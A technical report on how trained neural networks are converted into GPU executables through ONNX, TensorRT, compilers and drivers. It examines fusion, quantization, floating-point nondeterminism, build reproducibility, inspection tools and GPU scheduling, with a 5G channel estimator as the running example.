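# Opaque deployment software for neural networks and the missing trace from source model to executable

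## What happens between a trained network and the program that runs it?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Developers train the network by running example data through it and adjusting the weights until the outputs are close to the desired ones. They do this in a training framework, a software library such as PyTorch, usually by writing Python code. The product that uses the network, such as a base station, car or phone, often runs a different program instead of the framework. Other software generates this program from the trained network and adapts it to a particular device. For graphics processors (GPUs), chips that carry out thousands of arithmetic operations in parallel, the chip's maker supplies much of this conversion software, and users see only part of what it does.

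The *source model* is the trained network as exported from the training framework, with its graph of operations and its weights. The *executable* is all the compiled code, weights, libraries and configuration used to run the network on the target device. Developers do much of their testing on the source model rather than on the executable that users depend on.

*NVIDIA AI Aerial* (Cohen-Arazi, Roe and colleagues, 2025) describes replacing the channel estimator in a 5G base station with a convolutional network. The channel estimator works out how the path through the air has distorted a signal, so that the receiver can undo the distortion. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters (3 × 3 in this case), over its input and computes a weighted sum at each position. This network has 220,000 parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The team trained it in Python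 on 28 million simulated channels and compiled it with TensorRT, NVIDIA's inference runtime (software that optimises a trained network for a device and runs it there). In a real-time 5G test system with emulated phones, uplink throughput was more than 40% higher than with the conventional estimator.

### Opaque weights and opaque software

People who call neural networks black boxes usually mean that their weights are hard to interpret. Nobody can tell from the estimator's 220,000 weights why it returns a particular estimate, and having all of TensorRT's source code would not help. The opacity of deployment software is a separate problem. Even with a network of three weights whose behaviour everybody understood, an engineer would not know which instructions the GPU executes for it or in what order the GPU adds the numbers.

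Neural networks also lack a trace from requirements to weights. In conventional safety-critical software, an engineer can point from a written requirement to the lines of code that fulfil it. But if a network is required to keep the channel estimate accurate while the user walks, no particular weight corresponds to that requirement, because training spreads the behaviour over all of them. Even perfect deployment tools would not close this gap, because it arises before the source model exists. Likewise, explaining every weight would not show what the compiler did with them afterwards.

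### From framework to GPU

The usual route from PyTorch to TensorRT is through ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a widely used open format for describing trained networks. The table below lists the steps for a network like the channel estimator. From here on, a *kernel* is a routine that runs on the GPU and computes one operation or several fused ones.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who wrote the software |
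|---|---|---|---|
| Export | Python network, example inputs | ONNX file: graph and weights | PyTorch project |
| Graph optimisation | ONNX graph | Smaller graph, some weights changed | NVIDIA (or the ONNX Runtime project, for that runtime) |
| Choice of kernels | Optimised graph, target GPU | Engine: a serialized, device-specific program | NVIDIA |
| Compilation to machine code | Kernel code | Binary for one family of GPUs | NVIDIA, in its compiler or its driver |
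| Loading | Engine file | Code and weights in GPU memory | NVIDIA |
| Memory allocation | Sizes of inputs and intermediate results | Buffers on the GPU | NVIDIA, and the application's developer |
| Launch | Input data | Output data | The application's developer makes the call, NVIDIA's software carries it out |

The first step is export. The exporter takes the network and example inputs, records the operations on tensors (arrays of numbers) as a graph, and drops the Python code around them. According to PyTorch's *torch.export-based ONNX Exporter* (2025), any example argument that is not a tensor becomes a constant in the exported model, so a setting passed as a plain integer stays at that value. The exporter also records the origin of each node in the graph, including, where available, the line of Python that produced it, so the trace back to the source model is good at this step. The exporter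 optimises the graph by default, but it compares the exported file with the original only if the developer switches that check on. *GPU-Accelerated Optimization of Transformer-Based Neural Networks for Real-Time Inference* (Mukherjee and Cha, 2026) reports such a comparison for two language models, BERT-base and GPT-2, in which every output value changed by less than 6 × 10⁻⁶.

The resulting file lists nodes, each of which names an operator, such as a convolution, and the values it reads and writes. The file also stores the weights as named tensors. The ONNX specification defines what this graph means but intentionally not how to compute it, so a runtime may interpret the graph, translate it into code or build it into hardware. Node names are optional in the specification and are meant to help with diagnosis.

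**Graph optimisation.** A runtime rewrites the graph before it runs anything. It computes constant parts in advance, removes steps without effect and merges neighbouring operations, which engineers call layer fusion. Take a common opening sequence: a convolution, a batch normalisation (which rescales the result with a mean and variance recorded during training) and a ReLU (which replaces negative values by zero). For a single weight *w* and bias *b*, the first two operations compute

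y = γ(wx + b − μ)/σ + β,

where μ is the recorded mean, σ the square root of the recorded variance plus a small constant, and γ and β are learned numbers. The same function needs only one multiplication and one addition if the runtime stores w′ = γw/σ and b′ = γ(b − μ)/σ + β. With w = 2, b = 1, μ = 3, σ = 2, γ = 6 and β = 0.5, the new weight is 6 and the new bias −5.5. An input of 2 gives 6.5 either way. But the trained weight 2 no longer occurs anywhere in the program, and the normalisation node has gone, as AMD's *ONNX Model Passes* describes for AMD's own tool.

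TensorRT can fuse the ReLU with them too. Run separately, the ReLU would need a second kernel to process the convolution's output. In the fused version, the convolution kernel applies the ReLU itself, and TensorRT gives the merged layer a name such as "conv1 + relu1", a convention set out in NVIDIA's *Layer Fusion Catalog*. The fused layer's output does not include the value between convolution and ReLU, so a tester cannot compare that value there. Mukherjee and Cha report that TensorRT fused 87 of BERT's 312 layers when it built the engine in 32-bit arithmetic, and 94 in 16-bit arithmetic.

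Fusion of this kind leaves the function unchanged in exact arithmetic, but some other optimisations do not. ONNX Runtime is the main open alternative to TensorRT. Its developers describe its basic rewrites as semantics-preserving, but its attention fusion for GPUs, which is on by default, uses an approximation. They judge the effect negligible because one BERT model's scores on a question-answering test were almost the same (87.05 and 87.03).

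TensorRT has several kernels for each layer. Its builder times them on the target GPU and keeps the fastest. Other work on the GPU disturbs the timing, so two builds from the same source model can end up with different kernels. The build's output, called an engine, works by default only with the TensorRT version and GPU model used to build it. Mukherjee and Cha's BERT builds took 2 to 3.5 minutes.

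**Compilation to machine code.** Programmers usually write GPU code in a language like C++. A compiler turns it into PTX, an assembly language for an idealised NVIDIA GPU, and a second compilation step turns the PTX into binary code for a real one. A library can ship the binary, the PTX or both. Every program reaches the GPU through a software layer called the driver. NVIDIA's *The CUDA platform* explains that when an application loads PTX, the driver compiles it on the user's machine and keeps a copy until the driver is upgraded. An unchanged application file can therefore run on newly generated machine code after an update. NVIDIA's *How TensorRT-RTX Works* describes a sister product of TensorRT that is designed to work this way, with hardware-specific kernels generated only on the end user's GPU. For other kernels, customers see only the binary. *Xtrace* (2026), a study of tools that record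 what happens inside GPU kernels, notes that kernels from vendor libraries such as cuDNN, NVIDIA's collection of neural-network routines, come without source code.

**Loading and memory.** The application passes the engine file to the runtime, which copies the weights to GPU memory. For the channel estimator, that is about 880 kilobytes at four bytes per weight. The runtime then sets up an execution context, which holds the state of one running copy of the network. Intermediate results also need memory, and according to NVIDIA's *How TensorRT Works*, two results that the program never needs at the same time share one block. Anyone inspecting GPU memory therefore has to know when an address was read, as well as the address itself, to tell which layer's output it held.

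To launch the network, the application fills the input buffers and makes one call. The runtime queues the kernels on the GPU and often returns control before the GPU has finished, so the application has to wait explicitly for the result.

In the 5G system, the engine was only one part of the executable. Cohen-Arazi and colleagues allow for small hand-written kernels before and after it, for example to split complex numbers into real and imaginary parts and join them again. They trained separate networks for eleven levels of signal quality and five bandwidth configurations (55 networks, if every pairing has its own), and the software selects one at run time. A setting in a text file controls whether the receiver uses a neural estimator at all. None of these choices appears in the graph of any single source model, and a mistake in one of them would spoil the output even if the network were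 compiled perfectly.

Most products still pass through several separate software stacks between training and deployment, but this long chain is an industry convention rather than a technical necessity. *Meganeura* (2026) presents a system that keeps training and deployment in one compact stack, on the grounds that every boundary between stacks repeats the work of conversion, numerical policy and correctness checking.

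### Quantization

Quantization means storing numbers in fewer bits. A common scheme replaces 32-bit floating-point weights with 8-bit integers, which run from −128 to 127. The developer or a tool picks a scale *s*, stores q = round(w/s) and computes with s × q in place of *w*. If the largest weight in a layer is 1.27, a scale of 0.01 covers the layer. The weight 0.734 then becomes 73, which stands for 0.73, an error of 0.004. For values within range, the error never exceeds half the scale, but an intermediate result of 1.5 on the same scale would be capped at 127 and treated as 1.27.

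Quantization would shrink the estimator's weights from 880 to 220 kilobytes, but unlike the fusion example, it would produce a mathematically different function. Where the decision to quantize is recorded depends on the tool. According to NVIDIA's *TensorRT Capabilities*, conversion to 8-bit integers requires explicit quantization layers in the network, which are visible in its graph. Mukherjee and Cha, who used the older TensorRT 8.6.1, assigned 16-bit or 32-bit arithmetic to individual layers while building the engine, after the ONNX file was complete. Their 16-bit BERT engine took up 224 megabytes, compared with 438 for the 32-bit version.

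### Why two correct programs can disagree

Even without quantization, computers round. A floating-point number has a fixed count of significant binary digits, and the hardware rounds each result to the nearest number it can represent. The 16-bit format has eleven such digits. Between 2048 and 4096 this leaves only the even integers. The sum 2048 + 1 falls exactly halfway between 2048 and 2050, and the standard rule for ties (take the neighbour whose last binary digit is 0) sends it back to 2048. Hence

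(2048 + 1) + 1 = 2048, but 2048 + (1 + 1) = 2050.

The first program loses both ones and the second keeps them, though neither has a bug. The same thing happens on a smaller scale in 32-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA's white paper *Floating Point and IEEE 754 Compliance for NVIDIA GPUs* gives an example in which adding three numbers in two different orders produces results that differ in the last binary digit, although every addition follows IEEE 754, the international standard for floating-point arithmetic.

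Another source of disagreement is the fused multiply-add, an instruction that computes x × y + z and rounds once at the end. Without it, the hardware rounds the product and then rounds the sum. For example, the exact value of 1.0008² − 1 is 0.00160064. With five significant decimal digits, a fused instruction returns 0.0016006, while separate steps round the square to 1.0016 and return 0.0016. Separate rounding can lose the result entirely. In the white paper's binary example, with A = 1 + 2⁻²³ and B = −(1 + 2⁻²²), A × A + B yields 2⁻⁴⁶ with the fused instruction and zero without it. When the white paper appeared in 2011, ordinary PC processors had no fused instruction, so the same code gave zero on the processor and 2⁻⁴⁶ on the GPU, although both answers conform to the standard.

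This matters for neural networks because they consist mostly of long sums. One 3 × 3 filter over 32 channels adds up 288 products for every output value. A kernel can add them one after another, use fused instructions throughout, or split them into halves, sum each half and combine the two. Each method gives identical results on every machine that follows the standard, but different methods can give different results. Recent GPUs also contain special units that multiply whole blocks of matrices. *Generalized Methodology for Determining Numerical Features of Hardware Floating-Point Matrix Multipliers* (2025) characterises such units partly by how many products they accumulate before they round to the output format. Two chips that differ in this number can produce different results even if the order of the products is the same.

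ONNX does not prescribe an implementation, and the builder chooses kernels by timing them, so two engines built from the same file may add numbers in different orders and return slightly different results. Both are correct programs for that model. NVIDIA states that, except for two layer types, a single finished engine gives the same output for the same input in the same runtime environment, although the result can change with the input's position in a batch or with the other inputs in that batch. The company calls the effect of different kernels on the final result usually very small. That is plausible for a channel estimate, where the last digits hardly matter, but if a network has to choose between two labels with nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can flip the choice.

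Exact equality is therefore too strict a test of whether a build went well, so engineers compare outputs within a tolerance. Mukherjee and Cha accepted an export if no output deviated by more than 10⁻⁴. Somebody has to justify the tolerance for the task at hand, which the compiler cannot do.

### What an engineer would want to know

*Traceability* is the ability to link each part of an executable to the part of the source model it implements, and vice versa. In the batch-normalisation example, a traceable build would record that the stored weight 6 came from the trained weight 2 and the values of γ and σ. Tracing from the executable to the model would also expose code that doesn't correspond to anything in the model.

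*Semantics preservation* means that the executable computes what the source model specifies, exactly or within a stated error. It is independent of traceability. An engineer may know the origin of every instruction in a program that computes the wrong results, or may be unable to tell how a correct program was produced.

The *worst-case execution time* (WCET) is an upper bound on how long a program can take on a given device. It matters when a result that arrives late counts as wrong. The test system of Cohen-Arazi and colleagues used a radio configuration with half-millisecond time slots, and a receiver that falls behind loses data. Ordinary benchmarks do not establish this bound. Mukherjee and Cha timed 100 runs per configuration and reported averages and percentiles up to the 99th. These figures are sound for comparing speeds, but the slowest possible run may take much longer than any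 of them.

*Assurance* is documented grounds for confidence that a system meets its requirements. It covers the other properties to the extent that the requirements include them. A developer's private confidence, even if well founded, does not count as assurance until someone else can examine the grounds for it.

Developers commonly check the deployed program by comparing its outputs with those of the original model. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) reports a typical case from LHCb, a particle-physics experiment at CERN, in which a small network was exported to ONNX, run on a GPU and checked against the results of the Python version. Such agreement is evidence that the two versions match, but only for the inputs tested, with one engine and one driver. It does not show that they will agree on other inputs or after the next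 build. Anyone who has to rely on such a system therefore needs to know what evidence links the program that runs to the model that its developers tested.

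## What does an inference runtime reveal about its compilation?

An inference runtime makes many of the decisions that make the executable differ from the source model, so its records are the natural place to look for a link between the two. TensorRT is a useful case because NVIDIA documents its behaviour at length, most recently for version 11 in 2026, but keeps its core closed. NVIDIA's public code repository, *TensorRT Open Source Software*, contains the ONNX parser, sample applications and plugins (add-on routines for individual layers), but not the optimiser that turns a parsed graph into an engine.

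### From graph to engine

A build starts with the parser, which reads the ONNX file and adds the corresponding layers to TensorRT's description of the network. Because the parser is open source, an engineer can follow this step line by line.

Every tensor in that description has a number format. According to NVIDIA's *Precision Control*, TensorRT has accepted only *strongly typed* networks since version 11.0, which means that the builder must use the precision the model specifies for each tensor. This improved traceability considerably. NVIDIA's *Algorithm Selection and Reproducible Builds* explains that in version 10, competing implementations of a layer could run at different precisions, so their measured speed could determine the layer's precision. One build setting still affects precision by controlling whether layers with 32-bit numbers may use TF32, a mode in which the GPU's matrix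 units round their inputs to fewer digits.

The builder then fuses layers. NVIDIA publishes a catalogue of the patterns the builder looks for, with conditions for many of them. For example, a convolution can be fused with a GELU (a smooth relative of the ReLU) only if the input and output are both 16-bit floating-point or both 8-bit integer, and only on GPUs of the Turing generation or later. The fused layer may use options inside NVIDIA's kernels that customers cannot set when they describe a network, so an engineer cannot always rebuild the fused network by hand in TensorRT's interface to compare it with the original.

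The builder then chooses kernels. NVIDIA calls each candidate implementation of a layer a *tactic*. According to NVIDIA's *Optimizing TensorRT Performance*, the timing test runs each tactic at least four times and averages the results. The builder tries to minimise the time of the whole engine, so it may reject the fastest kernel for a layer if neighbouring layers need the data in a different layout. Builds take from a few seconds to tens of minutes. Lowering the optimization level, a setting that determines how long the builder searches, shortens the build but may produce a slower engine.

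Finally, the builder writes the engine file, which contains the optimised graph, the compiled kernels and references to any plugins. NVIDIA tells customers to treat these files as carefully as any other native program.

### Why successive builds differ

Timing noise matters most when two tactics are almost equally fast. Suppose that kernel A takes 50.0 microseconds and kernel B 50.4, and that single measurements of each have a standard deviation of 1 microsecond. The average of four runs then has a standard deviation of 1/√4 = 0.5 microseconds, and the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71 microseconds. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, B looks faster than A in about 29% of builds. Two builds therefore agree on this layer with probability 0.71² + 0.29² ≈ 0.59. For a network with ten such layers, they agree on all ten with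 probability 0.59¹⁰, or about half a percent.

The wrong choice adds 0.4 microseconds, which hardly anyone would notice. But A and B may round differently, so NVIDIA warns that engines from separate builds typically won't return bit-identical results.

Some of the noise is not random. An idle GPU runs at a low clock frequency and takes a moment to speed up when work arrives, which can make the first tactic the builder tries look slower than it is. Averaging more runs reduces random scatter (eight runs instead of four would lower the 29% to 21%), but to deal with the changing clock speed, NVIDIA recommends locking the frequency before the build.

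Besides noise, the result depends on the conditions of the build. Some tactics need temporary working memory, and the builder skips any that need more than the developer allows. The builder normally takes its measurements on an otherwise idle GPU. If the finished product will share its GPU with other programs, NVIDIA suggests restricting the builder to a fraction of the chip, for example 50%, so that it picks kernels that suit the expected load. The engine therefore reflects an assumption about GPU load that is not recorded in the source model.

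To repeat a build, a developer can save the *timing cache*, a file of measured times for each layer configuration. The builder then reuses these times instead of timing the same kernels again. NVIDIA says TensorRT can be made to select an identical set of tactics if the cache, network and settings are the same. But the cache is valid only for one type of device, one version of CUDA (NVIDIA's platform for GPU programs) and one version of TensorRT. It also covers only the most common layer types, such as convolution, pooling and matrix multiplication. For other layers, timing noise can presumably still change which tactics the builder selects.

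When the editable cache is turned on, the build log lists the available tactics for each layer and the one the builder chose, and the developer can assign a particular tactic to a layer for the next build. NVIDIA recommends this when a rebuilt engine has become less accurate because of a bad tactic. According to NVIDIA's *Algorithm Selector*, an older interface, deprecated in version 10.8 in favour of the editable cache, let an application take part in the selection directly and reported the time and working memory of each candidate. A log and a saved cache from the build that went into the product are the best available evidence of which kernels it contains. They make the choice repeatable but identify each kernel only by name.

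### What the inspection tools show

TensorRT's engine inspector lists the layers of a finished engine. According to NVIDIA's *Engine Tools and Debugging*, it prints only the layers' names by default. The developer has to request further details before the build, because they are stored in the engine file. Someone who receives an engine built without these details cannot get them from it later.

NVIDIA's sample of a detailed entry illustrates how far the trace goes. It lists the seven ONNX nodes that were fused into one layer: a convolution, a ReLU activation, a max-pooling node and four nodes that convert numbers to or from 8-bit integers. It also names the tactic, whose label contains the GPU generation and a tile size of 8 rows by 120 columns. An engineer can tell from the entry which part of the source model the kernel implements, so it provides traceability, as defined earlier, at the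 level of layers.

The trace is much weaker for the weights. The entry lists three arrays of constants, all with machine-generated names. One holds 64 × 3 × 7 × 7 integers, evidently the convolution's filters. The other two hold 64 floating-point numbers each, probably the filters' scales in one and their biases in the other. The entry does not give the origin of these two arrays or the formula that produced them. In the earlier batch-normalisation example, a record like this would show that the engine contains an array of weights, but not that the 6 came from a trained weight of 2.

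The inspector used to have larger gaps. NVIDIA's *Engine Inspector* acknowledged that in version 10 it left out the layers inside some subgraphs, because a newer optimiser that handled them was not yet connected to it. The current documentation no longer contains that warning. NVIDIA's *TensorRT 11.0.0 Release Notes* mention changes to the inspector's output format, so companies that built their own checks on the old format may have to adapt them.

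An engineer may also want to see the values passed between layers, for instance to find where the engine starts to deviate from the source model. TensorRT offers two ways to do this while the network runs. The developer can mark a particular tensor before the build, but this may prevent a fusion that would have eliminated the tensor, in which case the engine being examined differs from the one in the product. The developer can instead mark all tensors that survive fusion. This leaves the fusions intact, but TensorRT reports these tensors under internal names that do not match those in the inspector, and it cannot mark some of them at all.

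Customers cannot see the kernels' source code, and NVIDIA's *LICENSE AGREEMENT* prohibits them from reverse engineering, decompiling or disassembling the software. They can only partly determine why a fusion took place. The build log shows which fusions took place, and the catalogue gives general conditions, but some of these are vague. For example, the catalogue states that two convolutions of a certain kind "can sometimes be fused", and it mentions a limit on the size of a fused chain of element-by-element operations without giving the number. Even when a pattern matches, the builder checks whether one of its kernels supports the combination, and customers have no complete list of supported combinations.

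In a forum post about TensorRT 8.2, *TensorRT explicit quantization layer fusion*, a user reported that one 8-bit version of an image classifier had about 15% higher throughput than another because TensorRT had fused a convolution with the pooling layer after it. The user tried several settings but could not get the same fusion in the other version or find its conditions in the documentation. The current catalogue gives one condition, that both layers must have the same precision. Knowing this would help rule out a cause, though meeting the condition still would not guarantee the fusion.

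### Where the memory goes

NVIDIA distinguishes four uses of GPU memory when an engine runs.

| Class | Contents | Allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The network's constants, after fusion | When the application loads the engine; all its execution contexts share them |
| Persistent | Data that some kernels keep between runs, such as masks for the edges of an image | When the application creates an execution context, for as long as the context exists |
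| Activation | Intermediate results on their way from one layer to the next | Usually with the context, but the application can supply the memory |
| Scratch | Temporary working space for a kernel | Together with the activation memory |

Activation memory and scratch memory share space where possible. Consider a chain of layers that produces intermediate results of 8, 6 and 4 megabytes. The second layer reads the 8 and writes the 6, so the engine needs 14 megabytes while it runs. The third layer no longer needs the first result, so its 4 megabytes of output can go in that space. Activation memory is therefore 14 megabytes instead of 18. If the third layer also needs 3 megabytes of scratch space, they fit in the 4 megabytes still free. If the second layer needs those 3 megabytes instead, there is no free space and the total rises to 17. Both totals agree with NVIDIA's range, which runs from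 the activation memory alone to the activation memory plus the largest scratch requirement.

An application can query the total before it runs anything, which helps anyone who must show that a device will not run out of memory. It can also supply this memory itself as a single block. TensorRT divides the block among layers internally, and the inspector's sample entry lists each tensor's size and layout but not its address. The application in the example could obtain the 14-megabyte total, but not the location of the second layer's output within that memory at a given time.

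Developers can also cap the scratch space that tactics may use by setting a memory pool limit before the build. The limit is the GPU's entire memory by default, a default that NVIDIA calls "almost always wrong for production". At run time, developers can attach a custom allocator, which is application code that receives TensorRT's requests for GPU memory and can log or refuse them.

However, the custom allocator may miss some allocations. NVIDIA's examples are internal allocations by plugins and buffers that belong to CUDA's work queues, and other libraries in the same process can also bypass the allocator. For a hard limit, NVIDIA advises developers to check the total that CUDA reports for the device. Even this figure can be inaccurate on chips where the processor and GPU share one memory, which are common in embedded products. TensorRT's tools can therefore bound the memory that the engine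 requests, but developers still have to measure part of the whole process's memory use.

### What the determinism guarantee covers

NVIDIA guarantees that a single finished engine produces the same output for the same input in the same runtime environment, with exceptions for fill layers and scatter layers. A *fill layer* can generate random numbers, in which case each run advances the random-number generator and the next run gets different values. A *scatter layer* writes values to positions specified by a list of indices. If the list contains a position twice, then in two of the layer's modes TensorRT arbitrarily keeps one of the competing values.

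The guarantee also applies only within the same environment. By default, NVIDIA does not promise that an engine will remain compatible if the operating system, processor architecture, GPU model or TensorRT version changes. A cautious engineer would also keep the driver version fixed, since an update can change the machine code. NVIDIA asks customers to report any other variation as a bug.

Batching is a more common cause of variation than random numbers. A *batch* is a group of inputs that the GPU processes together, and an input's result can depend on its position in the batch and on the other inputs. NVIDIA describes a typical arrangement in which a server waits briefly after each request and combines it with any others that arrive in the meantime. A user who sends the same picture twice could therefore get slightly different scores because of what other people sent at the same time. To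 reproduce a suspicious result, an investigator would need the whole batch in its original order.

A build option called distributive independence removes part of this effect. It guarantees that TensorRT performs identical operations at every position along certain dimensions of a tensor, so identical inputs give identical outputs. For a matrix multiplication, these are all dimensions except those of the matrices themselves. By NVIDIA's definition, the guarantee therefore does not cover inputs stacked as the rows of one matrix, which is a common way to process *N* inputs at once. The option may also make the engine slower, and it rules out engines with several sets of kernels for different input sizes.

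### How much do open-source runtimes add?

ONNX Runtime, Apache TVM, XLA and PyTorch's compiler are open source, so engineers can read their fusion rules, whereas TensorRT only summarises its own. These tools also expose more of the intermediate steps. ONNX Runtime can save its optimised graph as an ordinary ONNX file. XLA, the compiler behind Google's JAX framework, can write out the program after each stage of optimisation. TVM, which generates code for many kinds of chips, can print its GPU code. PyTorch's compiler writes many of its GPU kernels in Triton, a readable language for GPU programming, with comments that name the operations each kernel came from. Engineers can check every line of such a kernel against the source model, which TensorRT does not allow.

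But open code does not make the result predictable. TVM's tuner runs candidate programs on the target device and keeps the fastest, and XLA and PyTorch's compiler can also time competing versions of an operation. Anyone can read the selection rule, but explaining why a particular kernel was chosen requires the measurements from that build. These measurements are subject to timing noise, as NVIDIA's are.

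Much of the arithmetic may also take place in closed code. On NVIDIA GPUs, open runtimes often call cuDNN for convolutions and cuBLAS, NVIDIA's linear-algebra library, for large matrix multiplications. The trace ends at the call to either library. The channel estimator consists largely of convolutions, so if an open runtime relied on cuDNN, the trace would cover everything except the most important part of the computation.

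Open compilers sometimes hand entire sections of a network to TensorRT, as the open-source tool Torch-TensorRT does for PyTorch. PyTorch's *Compiler Phases* describes how the tool divides the network into subgraphs, goes through each TensorRT subgraph node by node, and adds the corresponding TensorRT layers. An engineer can inspect these steps, but TensorRT then fuses the layers and selects kernels as usual. According to PyTorch's *Engine Caching*, the tool also keeps a timing cache on disk that is always active, so a build can depend on measurements from an earlier one. ONNX Runtime, which is also open source, can pass work to TensorRT in a similar way. The forum post *Tensor-RT rejects engine cache pre-built on same device type*, with logs from September 2025, shows a TensorRT compatibility problem in such a configuration, with both an engine cache and a timing cache switched on.

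Finally, published code can be hard to work with. In *Orpheus*, Gibson and Cano (2020) rated several frameworks from 1 to 3 for how easily users can prototype and integrate new features. TVM and TensorFlow Lite, both open source, received a 1, PyTorch a 2, and their own small framework a 3. These ratings are old and reflect the experience of two people with a competing product, so they are weak evidence about TVM today. But the difficulty is real, because somebody has to understand a large compiler before they can use its source code as evidence.

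The main advantage of open source is that users can add what is missing. If PyTorch's compiler does not record where a folded weight came from, a company can change it to do so, but only NVIDIA can make that change to TensorRT.

### Why do vendors build runtimes this way?

Speed is the best-documented reason. Starting a kernel takes the processor on the order of microseconds. Fusing two kernels into one saves a start and avoids sending the intermediate result to GPU memory. The fastest kernel depends on the chip, the input size and the surrounding layers, so it is sensible to choose one by measuring on the device. Some optimisations also involve trade-offs. PyTorch's *CompilationSettings Reference* explains that Torch-TensorRT by default builds engines whose weights cannot be replaced later, because this allows TensorRT to merge weights more aggressively.

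Speed justifies the fusions and the timing but does not explain why customers receive so little information about them. The builder must have data on which weights it combined and how long each tactic took. It could write this data to a file during the build without slowing the finished engine, and the editable cache and detailed inspector output already provide some of it.

Trade secrets are a more likely explanation for the closed kernels. Fast GPU code takes much expert work, and competitors could learn from it. NVIDIA's licence terms fit this explanation, and an older licence even prohibited attempts to derive the software's "underlying ideas". NVIDIA does not state a motive in them, so this remains an inference. A customer that ships an engine in its product may also want to hide its network's structure from competitors, and TensorRT lets it build an engine that reveals no layer information.

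NVIDIA also wants to be able to change the software. Its *Architecture Overview* promises compatible public interfaces within a major version and a 12-month migration period for features that it withdraws. By default, the promise does not cover engine files or timing caches. NVIDIA can therefore replace a fusion rule or an entire optimiser between releases, and most customers benefit because they rebuild and get a faster engine. A detailed trace would make this harder, since customers would come to depend on the names and order of internal steps that NVIDIA now changes freely. A car maker that has to recheck its system after every change benefits less from frequent changes, and NVIDIA makes some exceptions to its versioning rule for TensorRT's safety runtime.

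## What is hidden in the GPU's compiler, driver and scheduler?

TensorRT's build records identify kernels by name. To find out which instructions a kernel contains, or how long it can take to run, an engineer has to examine the software beneath the runtime and the chip itself. NVIDIA documents some of these layers fully and others barely, and researchers have had to work out many of the undocumented rules by experiment.

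### From CUDA source to machine code

Programmers write GPU kernels in CUDA C++, NVIDIA's extension of C++, which the compiler first translates into PTX. NVIDIA specifies PTX in detail. A PTX instruction for a fused multiply-add, for instance, includes the rounding rule. But PTX allows any number of registers (the storage closest to the arithmetic units), while a real GPU has a fixed number. A second, closed-source compiler translates PTX into SASS, the machine code for one generation of GPUs. It assigns the real registers, orders the instructions and replaces some function calls with the function's code.

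These choices also affect how much work the GPU can do at once. Each multiprocessor of the Jetson TX2, a small NVIDIA computer for vehicles and robots, has 65,536 registers and can hold up to 2,048 threads (parallel copies of a routine). A kernel that needs 32 registers per thread can use all 2,048 threads, but if the compiler assigns 64 registers per thread, only 1,024 fit. An engineer normally can't read the register count from the PTX.

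NVIDIA supplies a short description of each SASS instruction and a disassembler that prints SASS as readable text. However, it does not publish complete timings for these instructions, and Bakita and Anderson (2024) note in *Demystifying NVIDIA GPU Internals to Enable Reliable GPU Management* that even the instructions' binary encodings are secret.

When an application launches a kernel, the call passes through two closed NVIDIA libraries. They can write the command directly to a buffer that the GPU reads, without involving the operating system. This saves time, but Bakita and Anderson point out that it makes launches hard to monitor.

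Another part of the driver runs inside the operating system and sets up these buffers. NVIDIA has published source code for this part since 2022, for newer GPUs on Linux. *SGDRC* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes most of NVIDIA's driver modules as closed, which doesn't fit these GPUs. But firmware on these GPUs now does much of the work the driver used to do, and NVIDIA distributes the firmware only as a binary.

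ROCm, AMD's counterpart to CUDA, is much more open. The table compares the two as of 2026.

| Layer | NVIDIA | AMD |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate code | PTX, with a full specification | The intermediate code of LLVM, an open-source compiler project |
| Compiler to machine code | Closed | Open source |
| Machine code | Instruction names and a disassembler, no encodings | Manuals with instructions and encodings |
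| Mathematical libraries | cuBLAS and cuDNN: documented functions, closed kernels | rocBLAS and MIOpen: open source |
| Libraries that launch kernels | Documented functions, closed code | Open source |
| Driver in the operating system | Source code available for Linux | Open source, part of Linux |
| Firmware | Binary only | Binary only |

ROCm is open source, so researchers can modify it. *ECLIP* (2025), for example, changes ROCm's runtime to add its own method of dividing the GPU, which PyTorch programs can use without modification. But researchers can't fully determine from the source code how the hardware orders its work. Bakita and Anderson cite earlier studies that had to investigate this on AMD's GPUs too.

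### How the GPU places work

A GPU contains several *streaming multiprocessors* (SMs), each with its own arithmetic units, registers and small, fast memory. The TX2 has two, and its successor, the Jetson Xavier, has eight. Programmers divide a kernel's threads into *thread blocks*. To add two arrays of 4,096 numbers, for example, they could use eight blocks of 512 threads, with one addition per thread. Each block runs on a single SM, which handles the threads in groups of 32, called *warps*, and switches to another warp when one has to wait for data.

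All SMs share a larger cache and the GPU's main memory, so two kernels on different SMs can slow each other down even though they use separate arithmetic units. In Jetson computers, the CPU also uses the same main memory.

A program submits its kernels and memory copies in *streams*. Operations in the same stream run in order, but those in different streams may overlap. NVIDIA documents these rules but not how the GPU chooses between waiting kernels or where it places their blocks.

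### Rules found by experiment

In *GPU Scheduling on the NVIDIA TX2*, Amert, Otterness and colleagues (2017) investigated the scheduling order using artificial kernels whose blocks each ran for one second. They recorded when each block started and ended, and which streaming multiprocessor (SM) it ran on.

One kernel had six blocks of 768 threads. Each of the TX2's two SMs could hold two of these blocks (1,536 of 2,048 threads), so four started and two waited. A second kernel, from another stream, had four blocks of 256 threads. Each SM had room for two of these in its remaining 512 thread slots, but none started until the GPU had placed the last two blocks of the first kernel. The team inferred that the GPU queues the kernels of one program and takes blocks only from the kernel at the front, so a small kernel can wait behind a large one even when there is room for it.

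Amert and colleagues acknowledged that experiments on a closed system cannot confirm such rules with certainty. Another of their rules stated that a kernel joins the queue as soon as it reaches the front of its stream. Bakita and Anderson found that this holds only if the program has enough *channels*, the buffers through which commands reach the GPU. By default, CUDA created eight channels for computation on the PCs they tested. They launched four kernels in each of nine streams on a GTX 1060 graphics card. Eight streams started almost immediately, but the ninth waited until the GPU had placed all the work from the first. When they raised the number of channels to nine, all the streams ran concurrently.

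The GPU follows its own rules when it assigns blocks to SMs, rather than assigning them in turn as many researchers had assumed. *Dissecting the CUDA scheduling hierarchy* (Sañudo Olmedo, Capodieci et al., 2020) tested that assumption against 7,000 kernel configurations on the Xavier. As the number of streams grew, the assumption gave the wrong placement in up to 96% of cases.

They then varied the block sizes of two kernels and derived a better rule. Suppose that an SM can hold *m* warps and already holds a block of *x* warps. A block of *y* warps from another stream goes to the same SM if

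m − x ≥ y × ⌊m/y⌋,

where ⌊m/y⌋ is m/y rounded down. (This is a simplified but equivalent form of their formula.) In words, the new block joins the old one if the SM could still take as many blocks of the new size as an empty SM could.

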